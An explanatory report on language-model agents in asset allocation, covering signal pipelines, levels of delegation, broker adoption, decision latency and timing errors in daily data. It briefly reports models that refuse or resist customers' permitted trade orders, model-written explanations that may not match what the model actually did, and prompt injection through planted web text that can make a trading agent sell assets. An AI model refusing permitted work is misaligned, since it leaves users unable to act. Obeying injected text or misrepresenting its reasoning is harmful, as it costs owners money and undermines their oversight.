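# Language Models in Automated Asset Allocation: Delay, Scope and Institutional Use

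## What does a language model do when it allocates assets?

Asset allocation means deciding what share of a portfolio to put into each investment or class of investments, such as company shares, government bonds and cash. Investors have long used computers for the calculations, but it was harder to automate the reading of company filings, central bank statements and news reports. For a long time, programs did little more with such text than count its positive and negative words.

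A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. It can answer questions about a document that was not in its training text, which makes it useful for the reading that asset allocation involves. An LLM agent is a model that a developer has connected to data and tools so that it can take steps towards a goal, such as looking up a price or placing an order. Private investors already use LLM agents in brokerage accounts, and researchers are designing them for pension funds and endowments. Whether that is safe depends largely on which part of the work the model does.

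*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the work into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding back into the next decision.

### One decision from start to finish

The owner of a hypothetical $100,000 portfolio wants 60% in a share fund, 30% in a bond fund and 10% in cash. Shares have done well lately, so the actual split has drifted to 64%, 27% and 9%. One afternoon the central bank publishes a statement on interest rates.

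The system first collects the statement and the current prices and holdings. Every document needs a time stamp, because a later test of the system is invalid if the model was given commentary published after the date of the decision being tested.

Next the model turns text into a signal, a score or label that should predict returns or risk. In the simplest method, the developer gives the model the statement and asks it to score the outlook for bonds over the coming month from −1 to +1, with reasons. Here the model takes the statement to mean that rates will fall. Existing bonds gain value when rates fall, so it scores bonds at +0.4. It scores shares at −0.2 because the statement also describes a weakening economy. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in financial prediction, notes that practical systems rarely use such scores raw. The systems calibrate the scores (checking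 what returns have followed a score of +0.4), discard those in which the model has low confidence, and match each name in the text to the right security. Many also retrieve dated source documents for the model to work from, which lowers the risk that it invents a fact.

The next step is to set the target weights. Suppose the rule is to start from the owner's long-term targets, add ten percentage points times each fund's score to that fund's weight, and adjust cash so that the total stays at 100%.

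| | Now | Long-term target | Signal | New target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund | $64,000 | 60% | −0.2 | 58% | sell $6,000 |
| Bond fund | $27,000 | 30% | +0.4 | 34% | buy $7,000 |
| Cash | $9,000 | 10% | none | 8% | supplies $1,000 |

Of the $13,000 in orders, $7,000 has nothing to do with the central bank. Rebalancing, which is trading back to target after prices have moved, would alone have meant selling $4,000 of shares and buying $3,000 of bonds. The language model accounts for the other $6,000.

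Before the system sends any order, it checks the targets against limits. Suppose ordinary code, outside the language model, rejects any target more than five percentage points from the long-term one. The new targets pass. If the model had scored bonds at +0.9, the target would have been 39% and the code would have rejected it. Now suppose the statement actually warned that rates would stay high, and the model missed a "not". The correct score was −0.4 and the correct bond weight was 26%. The portfolio now holds $8,000 too much in bonds, but it satisfies every limit because the limits restrict only how far a target can move from the long-term one, not whether it moves in the right direction.

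Execution turns the decision into completed trades. The system assumed a price of $100.00 for a unit of the bond fund but pays $100.10. The difference, called slippage, is ten basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent), which costs $7 on a $7,000 purchase. If slippage on the share sale costs another $3, the total is $10, or one basis point of the portfolio.

The yearly cost of trading depends on how often the system trades. This decision costs $10 and adds 13 percentage points to turnover, which is the value bought and sold in a year divided by the value of the portfolio. Orders of the same size every week would bring turnover to 676% and the yearly cost to $520. Placing them on each of 250 trading days would cost $2,500 a year, or 2.5% of the portfolio. Research does not always count these costs. Xia and colleagues found 80 systems that had been tested in a closed loop,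 meaning that the researchers followed the system's own trades through to a result, and the tests of 47 included explicit transaction costs.

The last step is the review, and nearly every study uses two measures, the Sharpe ratio and drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns (how widely they swing around their average). If the portfolio earns 7% in a year when safe deposits pay 3%, and volatility is 8%, the ratio is 0.5. Subtracting the cost of weekly trading lowers it to about 0.44, and subtracting the cost of daily trading instead lowers it to 0.19, even though the quality of the model's decisions is unchanged. Drawdown is the fall in value from a peak to the following low. A portfolio that falls from $108,000 to $97,200 has had a drawdown of 10% and needs a gain of about 11% to recover.

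To tell whether the language model helped, the owner needs to compare the portfolio with one that only rebalanced to 60, 30 and 10 and ignored the central bank, since neither number shows this. The agent may also store the outcome and consult it next time, so a misreading that turned out well by luck can influence later decisions.

### How much the owner hands over

The same sale of $6,000 in shares can involve very different amounts of human work. Most systems that people build use one of four arrangements.

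In the most cautious arrangement, the model summarises and a person decides. The owner reads a one-page summary of the central bank's statement, sets the portfolio weights and enters the orders. The owner might notice if the model has misread the statement, but omissions are harder to catch because the summary doesn't show what it left out. Fu recommends dated summaries that cite their source passages so that an analyst can check them, though the analyst may stop checking after many good summaries.

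Alternatively, the model supplies signals to a conventional optimiser, a program that searches for the weights with the best balance of expected return and risk under fixed limits. No person reads the statement in this arrangement, so the missed "not" goes straight into the calculation. The optimiser can make the error worse, because a small change in an expected return may shift the weights a lot, especially between investments that behave alike. The advantage is that everything after the score is a formula, which anyone can rerun to see why bonds went to 34%. Fu favours this approach and recommends keeping the generation of signals separate from allocation and risk control, ignoring news that is not material, and capping exposures.

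A developer can also drop the optimiser and ask the model for the percentages. The model can then take into account an owner's written statement that she needs $20,000 for a house in the spring, which a standard optimiser has no input for. But without a formula, the same statement might produce 58% in shares on one run and 55% on the next. The model also generates the reasons it gives, so it is hard to tell whether it considered how shares and bonds move together or merely wrote that it had. Xia and colleagues point out that making such explanations match what the system does takes structured logs of its decisions and inputs tied to actual observations.

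Finally, the model can set the weights and trade. This adds risks that have little to do with investment judgement. An agent that gets no confirmation may send its order twice and leave the share fund at 52%. Someone may also plant text on a web page that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Text that would only distort a summary can make a trading agent sell assets. Losses may also occur before anyone checks. The American retail broker Robinhood (2026) warns customers that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and adds that it does not supervise the agents they connect. Fu advises separating an agent's research from the routing of orders, and logging every prompt, retrieved document and tool call.

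The distinctions between these arrangements are less clear in practice. A customer who approves each order without reading it has in effect delegated the trade. An agent can also fail by doing too little. Robinhood's chief executive, Vladimir Tenev, told investors in July 2026 that general-purpose models are often unfamiliar with trading and will sometimes "fight you" when a customer wants an order placed. Such a refusal is a risk for someone who relies on an agent to cut a position.

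### Picking shares and dividing a portfolio

Much of the published evidence concerns a related task, predicting the returns of individual shares and trading on the predictions. This is the focus of Fu's survey, which draws on more than fifty primary studies. Among the systems that Xia and colleagues present as representative, FinAgent chooses actions on particular stocks, and AlphaAgent searches for formulas that predict returns. TradingAgents, in which several models take different roles, is closer to allocation because it also sets position sizes and controls risk.

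A model that is good at choosing between two carmakers may not be good at choosing between shares and bonds, which is a different problem. News about a company is plentiful and specific. Fu reports that news and social media matter mostly over short horizons, and that earnings calls, in which managers discuss results, matter on the day and for a few days after. The text relevant to whole asset classes is mainly what central banks and governments publish about policy and the economy. There is less of it than company news, and it affects many investments at once.

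The two tasks also differ in how long it takes to learn whether the model is any good. A system that ranks 500 shares every trading day for ten years makes about 1.25 million predictions. These overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, but still a lot. An institution that reviews its long-term targets each quarter makes only 40 decisions in the same period, so few that luck could easily explain the results.

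A single mistake can also do more damage in asset allocation than in stock trading. If a model misjudges one company among 500, the other 499 dilute the damage. In the invented portfolio, one misread statement put 8% of the money in the wrong place. Allocation also depends on how the assets behave together, chiefly whether bonds hold up when shares fall, and separate scores for each fund contain no information about that. A good record in stock trading is therefore some evidence that a model can read financial text, but only weak evidence that it can divide a portfolio.

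### Who uses these systems now

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. At first they could trade only shares, but by late July they could also trade options. One use Robinhood suggested at the launch was asset allocation, in which an agent checks a customer's holdings for concentration, finds what is over- or underweight, and rebalances the portfolio. According to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), some people were already using agents to rebalance.

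The Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total. On its earnings call of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) said that over 100,000 people had such accounts, and Tenev said that they typically put in fairly small sums. When an analyst asked how these customers' investments were performing, Tenev talked about the sophistication of their strategies and the growth in accounts, but gave no returns.

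金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language record of the October earnings call, records Tenev reporting more than $250 million in agentic accounts. By then, customers could run an agent inside Robinhood's own app, without an outside tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The company held nearly $400 billion for its customers, so agents managed about six basis points of that. If the number of agentic accounts has not fallen since July, the average one holds roughly $2,500 or less.

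An agent can analyse holdings across all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only with the money in its own separate account. If the owner of the invented portfolio had given an agent $2,500 of her share fund, the agent would see that shares made up 64% of the portfolio but could only reduce that to 61.5%. The separation limits the damage an agent can do, but most of these agents are probably managing only a small part of their customer's money. The published counts don't show how many divide money among asset classes and how many trade a handful of stocks.

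Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase as other platforms offering related services. Coinbase announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June. The article notes that older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE are not on the list.

Professional managers seem to delegate less, though the evidence is thinner. In August 2026, Angelo Calvello, who follows managers' use of new technology, wrote in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* that he keeps meeting managers who claim to use AI agents, and that most use them to run their operations more efficiently. People make the investment decisions. This is one observer's impression, backed by a link to a Bloomberg report on new hedge funds, and it doesn't show how much money is involved.

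Calvello's counterexample is a Swiss manager, Smart Wealth, whose software agents forecast prices and set portfolios with no human in the decision. He is an unpaid adviser to the firm, so his enthusiasm needs some discounting. The firm's founder, Miró Mitev, works with neural networks that are not language models, and by Calvello's account he and his team first applied them to the pension fund of a large European industrial company in the early 2000s. Fully automatic allocation is therefore about two decades older than the LLM agent, and institutions can use it without a language model.

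## How long does a decision take, and when does the delay cost money?

The invented $100,000 portfolio traded on the afternoon the central bank published its statement, but the example didn't account for delay. A real system needs time to fetch the statement, read it and place the orders, and prices keep moving while it does so. Latency is the time from new information becoming available to the order reaching the market. It runs to minutes in the LLM systems that researchers have timed, while the fastest conventional traders need less than a tenth of a millisecond. How much that gap matters depends on how long the information stays useful.

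### Where the minutes go

Data retrieval comes first. Each request is usually quick, but an agent may make dozens. The next step is inference, the computation that produces the model's text. A model generates its answer piece by piece, so pages of reasoning take far longer than a single score. In designs with several agents, messages add to the delay, because a manager agent can't start until the analysts' reports have arrived, and each round of debate requires more inference. The last step is order handling, which means checking limits, sending the order to the broker and waiting for someone in the market to take the other side.

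Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, looked for sources of delay in 15 academic designs. All 15 had to wait for inference and data services, and ten also had to wait for messages between agents. Wang and Saxena then timed five full runs of TradingAgents, a widely used open-source system, in its fastest configuration, with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning. The median run took more than 240 seconds.

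That is a lower bound, since most users would choose a stronger model. The released code also cannot send orders, so the measurement excludes order handling. Five runs give little information about the slowest run in a hundred, which may matter more to an investor than the median.

For comparison, Wang and Saxena collected typical times for other styles of trading from earlier literature. High-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react first to tiny price differences, takes less than 0.0001 seconds. Algorithmic trading in general takes less than 0.1 seconds, and trading within the day takes about one second. Daily or swing trading, where positions last for days, takes about ten seconds.

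A system that does more work before trading takes longer to decide. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes five months of paper trading (simulated trading at live prices) by Steward, a system of nine LLM agents. The median morning session took ten minutes. In that time, four analyst agents studied news, filings, economic data and prices, a manager agent set target positions, and a risk agent reviewed the plan before any order went out. When a call to a model fails, Steward retries up to seven times, with growing pauses, then switches to another company's model. The software stops any session that lasts 20 minutes, but no morning session reached that limit.

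Order handling can take longer than all of this. Steward sends its sales as limit orders, which set the lowest price the seller will accept, and waits for them before it buys. A limit order may never find a buyer at that price. Of Steward's 492 orders, 180 expired unfilled or were cancelled. These failed orders help explain why the portfolio had on average 56% of its money invested when the agents' decisions implied 79%. Risk rules that trimmed purchases and stop orders that sold holdings also contributed.

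Delay makes unfilled orders more likely, since the market may have moved away from the limit price by the time the order arrives. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that high latency cut the share of orders filled to 61% in a simulated stress test. After an unfilled order, the agent makes its next decision with a portfolio it did not plan to have. For this reason, *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test such systems, calls for rerunning the whole strategy whenever latency would change later trades, rather than subtracting a fixed charge from the original result.

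### What a late decision is worth

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, give the problem a simple mathematical form. In an ordinary test, a model receives what was known at time t and produces an action a, and the score depends only on how good that action was for the situation at t. Their version adds Δ, the time the model spends on inference:

reward = R(action at t + Δ, given the market at t + Δ)

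The total is the sum of these rewards over all decisions. An agent that starts reading at 14:00 and finishes at 14:04 gets the 14:04 price, even if its answer would have been good at 14:00. A historical test that fills the order at the 14:00 price leaves out this four-minute delay.

Suppose the first investor to trade on a piece of news has an expected gain before costs, or edge, of E. The edge shrinks as others trade on the same news. If it halves every h minutes, the edge left after a delay of d minutes is E × 2^(−d/h). For example, suppose the initial edge is 20 basis points, trading costs are 5, and the delay is four minutes. With a half-life of two minutes, the edge falls to 5 points, so the gain after costs is zero. With a half-life of 30 minutes, the edge is still about 18 points, which leaves about 13 after costs. The table gives the gain after costs, in basis points, for other combinations.

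| Half-life of the edge | 10-second delay | 4-minute delay | 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 7.6 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 minutes | 13.9 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| 30 minutes | 14.9 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| One trading day (390 minutes) | 15.0 | 14.9 | 14.6 |

The trade breaks even when the delay equals h × log₂(E/cost), which is two half-lives for these numbers. A larger edge allows a longer delay, but doubling it to 40 points adds only one half-life.

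The formula is an idealisation, and researchers seldom measure half-lives directly, but they can be estimated for, for example, the minutes after a company announces its earnings. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) simulated buying or short-selling 50 heavily traded American stocks from 2008 to 2020, according to how far each company's earnings differed from expectations. Trading immediately earned an average of 1.50% at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, but only 0.72% at the prices actually on offer. Waiting five seconds reduced that 0.72% to 0.41%, and with longer waits the return was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

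If the cost of crossing the spread stayed the same during those five seconds, the half-life is about 15 seconds and the break-even delay is about 14 seconds. This is a rough fit to two points, but the exact value hardly matters because TradingAgents would trade some 16 half-lives late. In the later part of the sample, 2016 to 2020, even an immediate trade earned nothing significant after the investor paid the spread.

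Other effects last much longer. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, finds that after news with hard numbers, such as earnings, prices keep drifting in the same direction for weeks. The two findings are compatible if most of the price move happens at once and a smaller part follows over the next weeks. An agent with a four-minute delay is too late for the first part but may still catch some of the second, although Christensen and colleagues cite recent studies that disagree on whether the slow drift after earnings still exists.

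There is also some direct evidence that LLM agents' decisions get worse when delayed. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents on shares and on the prediction market Polymarket, and delayed their actions to check whether they were merely guessing, because a delay would not make random guesses any worse. The delays systematically lowered the agents' performance, so their decisions did depend on current conditions.

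Even when the edge lasts a long time, the price moves while the agent works. If price changes are random and spread evenly over the 390 minutes of an American trading day, the typical movement during a delay of d minutes is daily volatility × √(d/390). A share fund with daily volatility of 1.5% typically moves about 0.15% in four minutes. On a day with volatility of 5%, it moves about 0.5%. For the $6,000 sale in the invented portfolio, these movements are about $9 and $30.

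These amounts differ from a lost edge because the price is as likely to rise as to fall, so the gains and losses should roughly cancel over hundreds of trades. They don't cancel when the agent is reacting to the same news as everyone else, because the market is then moving in the direction of the agent's own trade. An investor who has to make one large sale on a bad day also has no later trades to offset the loss.

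### Which decisions can wait

A system that takes four minutes to make a decision is too slow for some kinds of trading, but not all. It can't compete in high-frequency trading, where a decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, or in any strategy that tries to react to news before other investors do.

For daily trading, Wang and Saxena list a reference time of ten seconds. TradingAgents takes at least 24 times as long, but the table shows that the difference costs only about a tenth of a basis point when an edge halves in a day. Ten seconds is how long such systems typically take, and traders who hold positions for days can run slightly over it without losing their profit. Wang and Saxena use their reference times to judge how quickly a system can react to a market shock, and the ten-second figure is much more reasonable for that purpose.

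For an investor who reviews the allocation each quarter, the delay makes almost no difference. A quarter has about 63 trading days, or 24,570 minutes. If the advantage of holding more bonds halves over that time, a four-minute delay loses about 0.01 per cent of it. Such an investor would probably do better to let the model run for an hour, or to run it five times and compare the answers.

A short delay can still matter to a slow investor near the market's close. A decision that starts at 15:58 in New York and takes four minutes misses the stock exchange's 16:00 close. Unless the broker offers after-hours trading, the order then waits seventeen and a half hours, until 9:30 the next morning. Starting earlier is a more sensible fix than buying a faster model.

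Delay matters much more when the agent is selling to cut risk. Suppose the owner of the invented portfolio holds $64,000 in shares and has told the agent to sell the whole share fund if the market starts to collapse. The market then falls steadily by 5% over ten minutes. If the agent notices the fall at once and takes four minutes to decide, she loses about $1,280 before the order goes out. If it takes ten minutes, as Steward's morning session does, she loses $3,200. The square-root formula gives a much smaller figure, even at 5% volatility, because it assumes that price changes are random in direction, and in a crash they may not be.

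According to Wang and Saxena, one of the main dangers of latency is that a stop-loss that depends on the model's reasoning triggers too late to prevent the loss. Investors with slow strategies face this danger too. A pension fund that changes its targets four times a year may still need to reduce a position within minutes, for instance when it has borrowed to invest and the lender demands more collateral.

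### Buying speed with a smaller model

The most obvious way to reduce the delay is to use a faster model. A smaller model does less computation for each piece of text. A developer can also compress a model by storing its internal numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which speeds up the arithmetic but makes it less precise. Both methods tend to make the answers worse.

Kang and colleagues built HFTBench to measure this trade-off. The benchmark replays second-by-second trading data. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds a threshold, the agents receive the same information and start generating a response. A simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives faster agents better prices. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models, whose sizes are given in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on one day of Nvidia and Amazon data.

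| Model | Precision | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, with a fifth of layers at 4 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, with two fifths of layers at 4 | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |

Mild compression helped the larger model, but further compression halved the return. With three fifths of its layers at 4 bits, the model broke down and earned nothing. The smaller models were faster than the best large one but lost money. Kang and colleagues conclude that faster responses don't help when the decisions are poor, and can make losses accumulate faster.

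The result is less informative about the value of speed. The simulator imposes a price penalty that rises linearly with response time, so a faster agent with equally good judgement had to do better, by an amount that depends on the slope the researchers chose. The returns also come from only two stocks on 5 August 2024, when markets fell sharply worldwide, and the paper reports the best-performing setting for the mixed-precision models. A third version of the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly more compressed and 8 milliseconds faster than the 8-bit version, lost 7.25%, compared with 12.94% for the 8-bit version. Neither speed nor quality explains this difference well, which suggests noise in the results.

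Despite its name, HFTBench also doesn't test high-frequency trading in the usual sense. The winning model took 713 milliseconds, about 7,000 times the upper limit in Wang and Saxena's reference table. HFTBench does support the narrower point that using a weaker model to cut response time can lose more than it gains. This is a good reason to choose the better model for asset allocation, where seconds matter so little.

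### Parallel agents and quicker memory

Developers can also shorten the delay by running agents in parallel. If four analyst agents take 40, 50, 60 and 90 seconds, running them one after another takes 240 seconds, and running them at the same time takes 90. But analysts running at the same time can't build on or challenge each other's findings. The manager still can't start until the slowest analyst finishes, and the risk check can't start until the manager finishes. Steward's four analysts already work in parallel, and its morning session still takes ten minutes.

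Many agents look up similar past situations before deciding, and this step can also be made faster. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, compared two ways of doing this in their system, META. Searching through written reports took about 3.1 seconds per query. Comparing lists of numbers that describe recent prices, trading volume and technical indicators took about 0.006 seconds, roughly 500 times faster. Accuracy in predicting price direction also rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the asset.

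In a system that takes four minutes to reach a decision, saving three seconds shortens the delay by little more than 1%. Xu and colleagues tested META on historical prices in four-hour steps, without trading costs or live delays, so their experiment could not show whether the saved seconds made any money. The improvement in accuracy is the more useful finding, but a search that matches price patterns can't find an earlier occasion when the central bank used similar words.

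### Slow analysis, fast execution

In a hybrid design, a slow model analyzes the market and produces instructions before trading, and ordinary code carries them out in milliseconds. For the invented portfolio, the model could spend the evening analyzing the central bank's statement and set the targets at 58%, 34% and 8%. The next day, conventional software could sell the shares in small portions and stop if the price fell below a set level.

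Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading*, take this approach furthest. They argue that lengthy reasoning and negotiation among agents cause slippage and missed opportunities when prices move fast. In their system, TiMi, language models devise a strategy offline, adapt it to each pair of assets and write a trading program. The models run the program in simulation, turn its failures into mathematical constraints, and solve for better settings. If new settings don't fix a problem, the models rewrite a function, and they rewrite the strategy itself only as a last resort. The finished program trades minute by minute without calling a model.

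This also saves money, but only for frequent traders. Suppose one decision by the agents costs $1, one trade by the program costs a tenth of a cent, and the offline work costs $100. Over 10,000 trades, the hybrid would cost $110, while using the agents for every trade would cost $10,000. An investor who makes four decisions a year would spend $100 on the offline work to save about $4 a year.

The hybrid's drawback is that its code can't interpret text, so between updates it follows instructions written for the market as it was at the model's last update. If the central bank reverses its policy at noon, the program keeps buying bonds. TiMi is even more limited, because its designers left out news and social media, which they considered often misleading or late. That may suit a program that trades cryptocurrencies by the minute, but in asset allocation it would remove most of the reason for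 using a language model.

The evidence that TiMi makes money is also incomplete. Song and colleagues report live trading on more than 200 pairs, but *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* found that their paper doesn't reconcile after-cost returns across its historical, simulated and live results.

*AllPath* (2026) describes a system that one person runs for their own trading, in which a rules engine monitors positions continuously and a language model reviews the day each night and proposes changes. Each rule in a strategy has its own permission level, which lets it notify the owner, queue an order for approval, trade within risk caps, or act mechanically with no discretion for the model. Queuing orders for approval reintroduces delay, possibly hours if the owner is asleep. That delay is acceptable for a new investment idea but dangerous for a stop-loss, so it makes sense to set the permission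 separately for each rule.

Steward makes a similar split for risk. Its stop orders are held at the broker, and a check for large daily losses runs every 30 minutes without a model. In a sudden fall, the next check may start long after a four-minute agent would have finished, so the stop orders have to limit the loss. But an ordinary stop order sells at the next available price once the market reaches its trigger, and in a fast fall that price may be far below the trigger.

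Making the language model faster would not be a safe substitute for a fast rule-based path outside it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a crash became deeper when agents that sold on falling prices decided more often. They conclude that the rule-based path is the part of a trading agent that must be fast.

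## What does a signal read once a day or once a week miss?

For an investor who decides once a day or once a week, the minutes a model takes to read a text make almost no difference. The wait between decisions is far longer, and daily data leave out much of what happens during it. How much this matters depends mainly on how long the information in a text stays useful.

### How a daily record is built

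Prices are usually recorded once a day for each investment, at the close of trading (16:00 in New York). News articles arrive at all hours, so turning them into a daily record takes more work. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) had GPT-4o score articles about 30 Nasdaq stocks from 1 to 5 for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. For each trading day, they averaged the scores of all articles from that date and the three days before it. If there were no articles, they entered 3, the neutral score. Ten of the stocks, including Apple and Microsoft, had a non-neutral score on fewer than 5% of days.

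An agent that needs the closing price can decide only after the close, when it is too late to trade at that price. A careful test therefore fills its orders at the next day's opening price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a benchmark of this kind for 56 large American stocks. After every fifth close, or about once a week, the model receives prices, technical indicators and up to three headlines per stock from the last 72 hours, and replies with its orders.

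Suppose the central bank in the invented example published its statement at 14:00 on a Wednesday. A daily system would buy the bond fund at 9:30 on Thursday. A weekly system that decides on Fridays would buy it on Monday morning, nearly five days after the statement.

### What happens between two closes

Averaging a day's news loses the order of events. If a newspaper accuses a company of fraud at 10:00 (score 1) and a regulator clears it at 15:00 (score 5), the average is 3, the same as on a day with no news. The average would also be 3 if the accusation came last.

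Closing prices similarly leave out how the price moved during the day. Suppose a share fund closes at $100, falls to $93 by noon the next day and recovers to $99.50 by the close. The daily record shows a loss of 0.5%, but an owner with a stop order at $95 would have sold during the fall and lost at least 5%. Some daily records include the day's high and low, which would show the fall but not whether it came before or after the high.

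Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, also changes during the day. McInish and Wood found in 1992 that the gap between buying and selling prices on the New York Stock Exchange was wider around the open and the close. *Spectral divide-and-conquer MCMC for long stationary time series* (2026) cites their result as a reason to forecast trading costs around those times. A system that decides after the close and sends its orders at the open therefore trades at one of the more expensive times of the day. Wang allows for this by charging 5 basis points plus a tenth of the overnight price change, so buying a stock that has jumped 3% overnight costs at least 35 basis points.

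The longest gap is between the close and the next open, which lasts 17.5 hours on weeknights and 65.5 hours over an ordinary weekend. Glasserman, Krstovski and colleagues found in *Does Overnight News Explain Overnight Returns?* (2025) that about two-thirds of 2.4 million Reuters articles on large American companies appeared while the exchange was closed. Nearly all the American stock market's gains over the past 30 years also came overnight. Since 2000, overnight returns have exceeded daytime returns by an average of 2.75 basis points a day.

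An investor who holds shares continuously earns both the overnight and the intraday return, so the split between them doesn't affect her. The split is also hard to exploit. Buying at every close and selling at every open would cost 10 basis points a day if each trade cost 5, and Glasserman and colleagues accept that this turnover rules out a viable strategy. The split matters more to an agent that reads the news after the close and can't trade until morning, because much of the price reaction may happen before then.

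### A headline on the wrong side of the close

Daily data can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a company reports strong earnings at 16:05 and its shares open 4% higher the next morning. If a database stores only the date of the article, a historical test may match the article with that day's 16:00 closing price. The simulated agent then buys five minutes before the news came out, and its measured return includes the 4% gain.

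Wang measured this error with a rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bet against it after a headline about worse-than-expected results or a lowered outlook. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close, but lost 6.7 when headlines were released at their true publication time and trades started at the next open. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points by date and lost 8.3 by publication time.

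The error is largest for earnings news because companies often report in the evening. Of the earnings headlines that contained a new fact, 39% appeared after the close. But the error has its full effect only when both the date and the price are wrong. When Wang gave LLM agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next open, their returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news.

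A time-zone mistake does similar damage. A program that treats New York timestamps as Universal Time makes each headline available four hours early in summer. Weekly tests can hide such errors. Wang planted several in recorded runs and ran an automatic check, which randomises all data after a chosen day and looks for changes in what the agent saw up to that day. In the 2026 runs, the check missed every leak that lasted only a day, because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

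Researchers usually prevent the problem with a cut-off time. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) assigns articles published after 16:00, at weekends or on holidays to the next trading session. This affects 126,100 of its 359,908 articles, or 35%. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) uses a stricter rule, matching an article to that day's return only if it appeared before the market opened. One of its tests also delays every signal by a full trading day. These precautions mean that the simulated investor acts on older news.

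### How long text keeps predicting returns

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 label headlines about 4,123 American stocks as good, bad or neutral, using news from October 2021 to May 2024. After the first reaction, prices kept drifting in the direction of the label for one or two days. The drift was strongest in small stocks and after bad news. Buying stocks with good overnight news and shorting those with bad news earned 34 basis points a day before costs.

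The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices adjusted faster as more investors used language models. The timing fits this explanation, but results from one strategy over less than three years can't rule out other causes.

Tests on 2026 data find even less. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave models the news on S&P 500 companies at 9:15, 15 minutes before the open. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' readings and the stocks' price moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. For three commercial models, the correlation was between 0.074 and 0.077 with the overnight price change but almost zero with the change from open to close, so an investor who bought at the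 open was already too late. Even the overnight figure overstates how well the models predict prices, because trading before the open starts at 4:00 and part of the move had happened before the models read the news.

Dehkordi and colleagues also trained their own model, which at first seemed to do better. Its correlation with the whole day's move was 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025, when they were still choosing between models, but fell to 0.020 in the 2026 test, whose results they did not look at until their plan was final.

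In Wang's intraday data, the prices of ten heavily covered stocks moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings and guidance news within about an hour. A trader who entered at that point and held until the next day's close made another 0.41% after costs. With only 143 events, that gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real gain.

Some text seems to stay useful for longer. The weeks-long drift that Kargarzadeh finds after earnings news amounts to 0.22% between the sixth and twentieth trading days, compared with similar stocks. Trading costs of 10 basis points each for buying and selling would reduce that gain to 0.02%. After news about product launches, prices gave back 0.18% over the same days.

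The best evidence for reading news infrequently comes from Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*. They used a language model to turn each month's Reuters articles about a company into a list of numbers, then removed whatever they could predict from known data about the company. The remainder, which they call "pure news", predicted returns up to 18 months ahead, even though they used it only at the end of each month. A portfolio that bought the stocks with the best predictions and bet against those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 from 1996 to 2022, or 1.4 among larger companies. It is uncertain how much of the pure-news effect has survived since the sample ended, because the Sharpe ratio of Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy fell by another two-thirds between 2022 and early 2024.

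Share prices may also respond slowly to company filings. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a 2020 study by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, in which companies that substantially changed the text of their annual report underperformed for the next six months. This study also predates the wide use of language models.

If news arrives evenly and an investor acts every T trading days, the average share of a trading edge left when the investor acts is h × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (T × ln 2), where h is the edge's half-life in trading days.

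| Half-life of the edge | Daily decisions | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72% | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 month (21 days) | 98% | 92% | 72% | 42% |
| 6 months (126 days) | over 99% | 99% | 94% | 85% |

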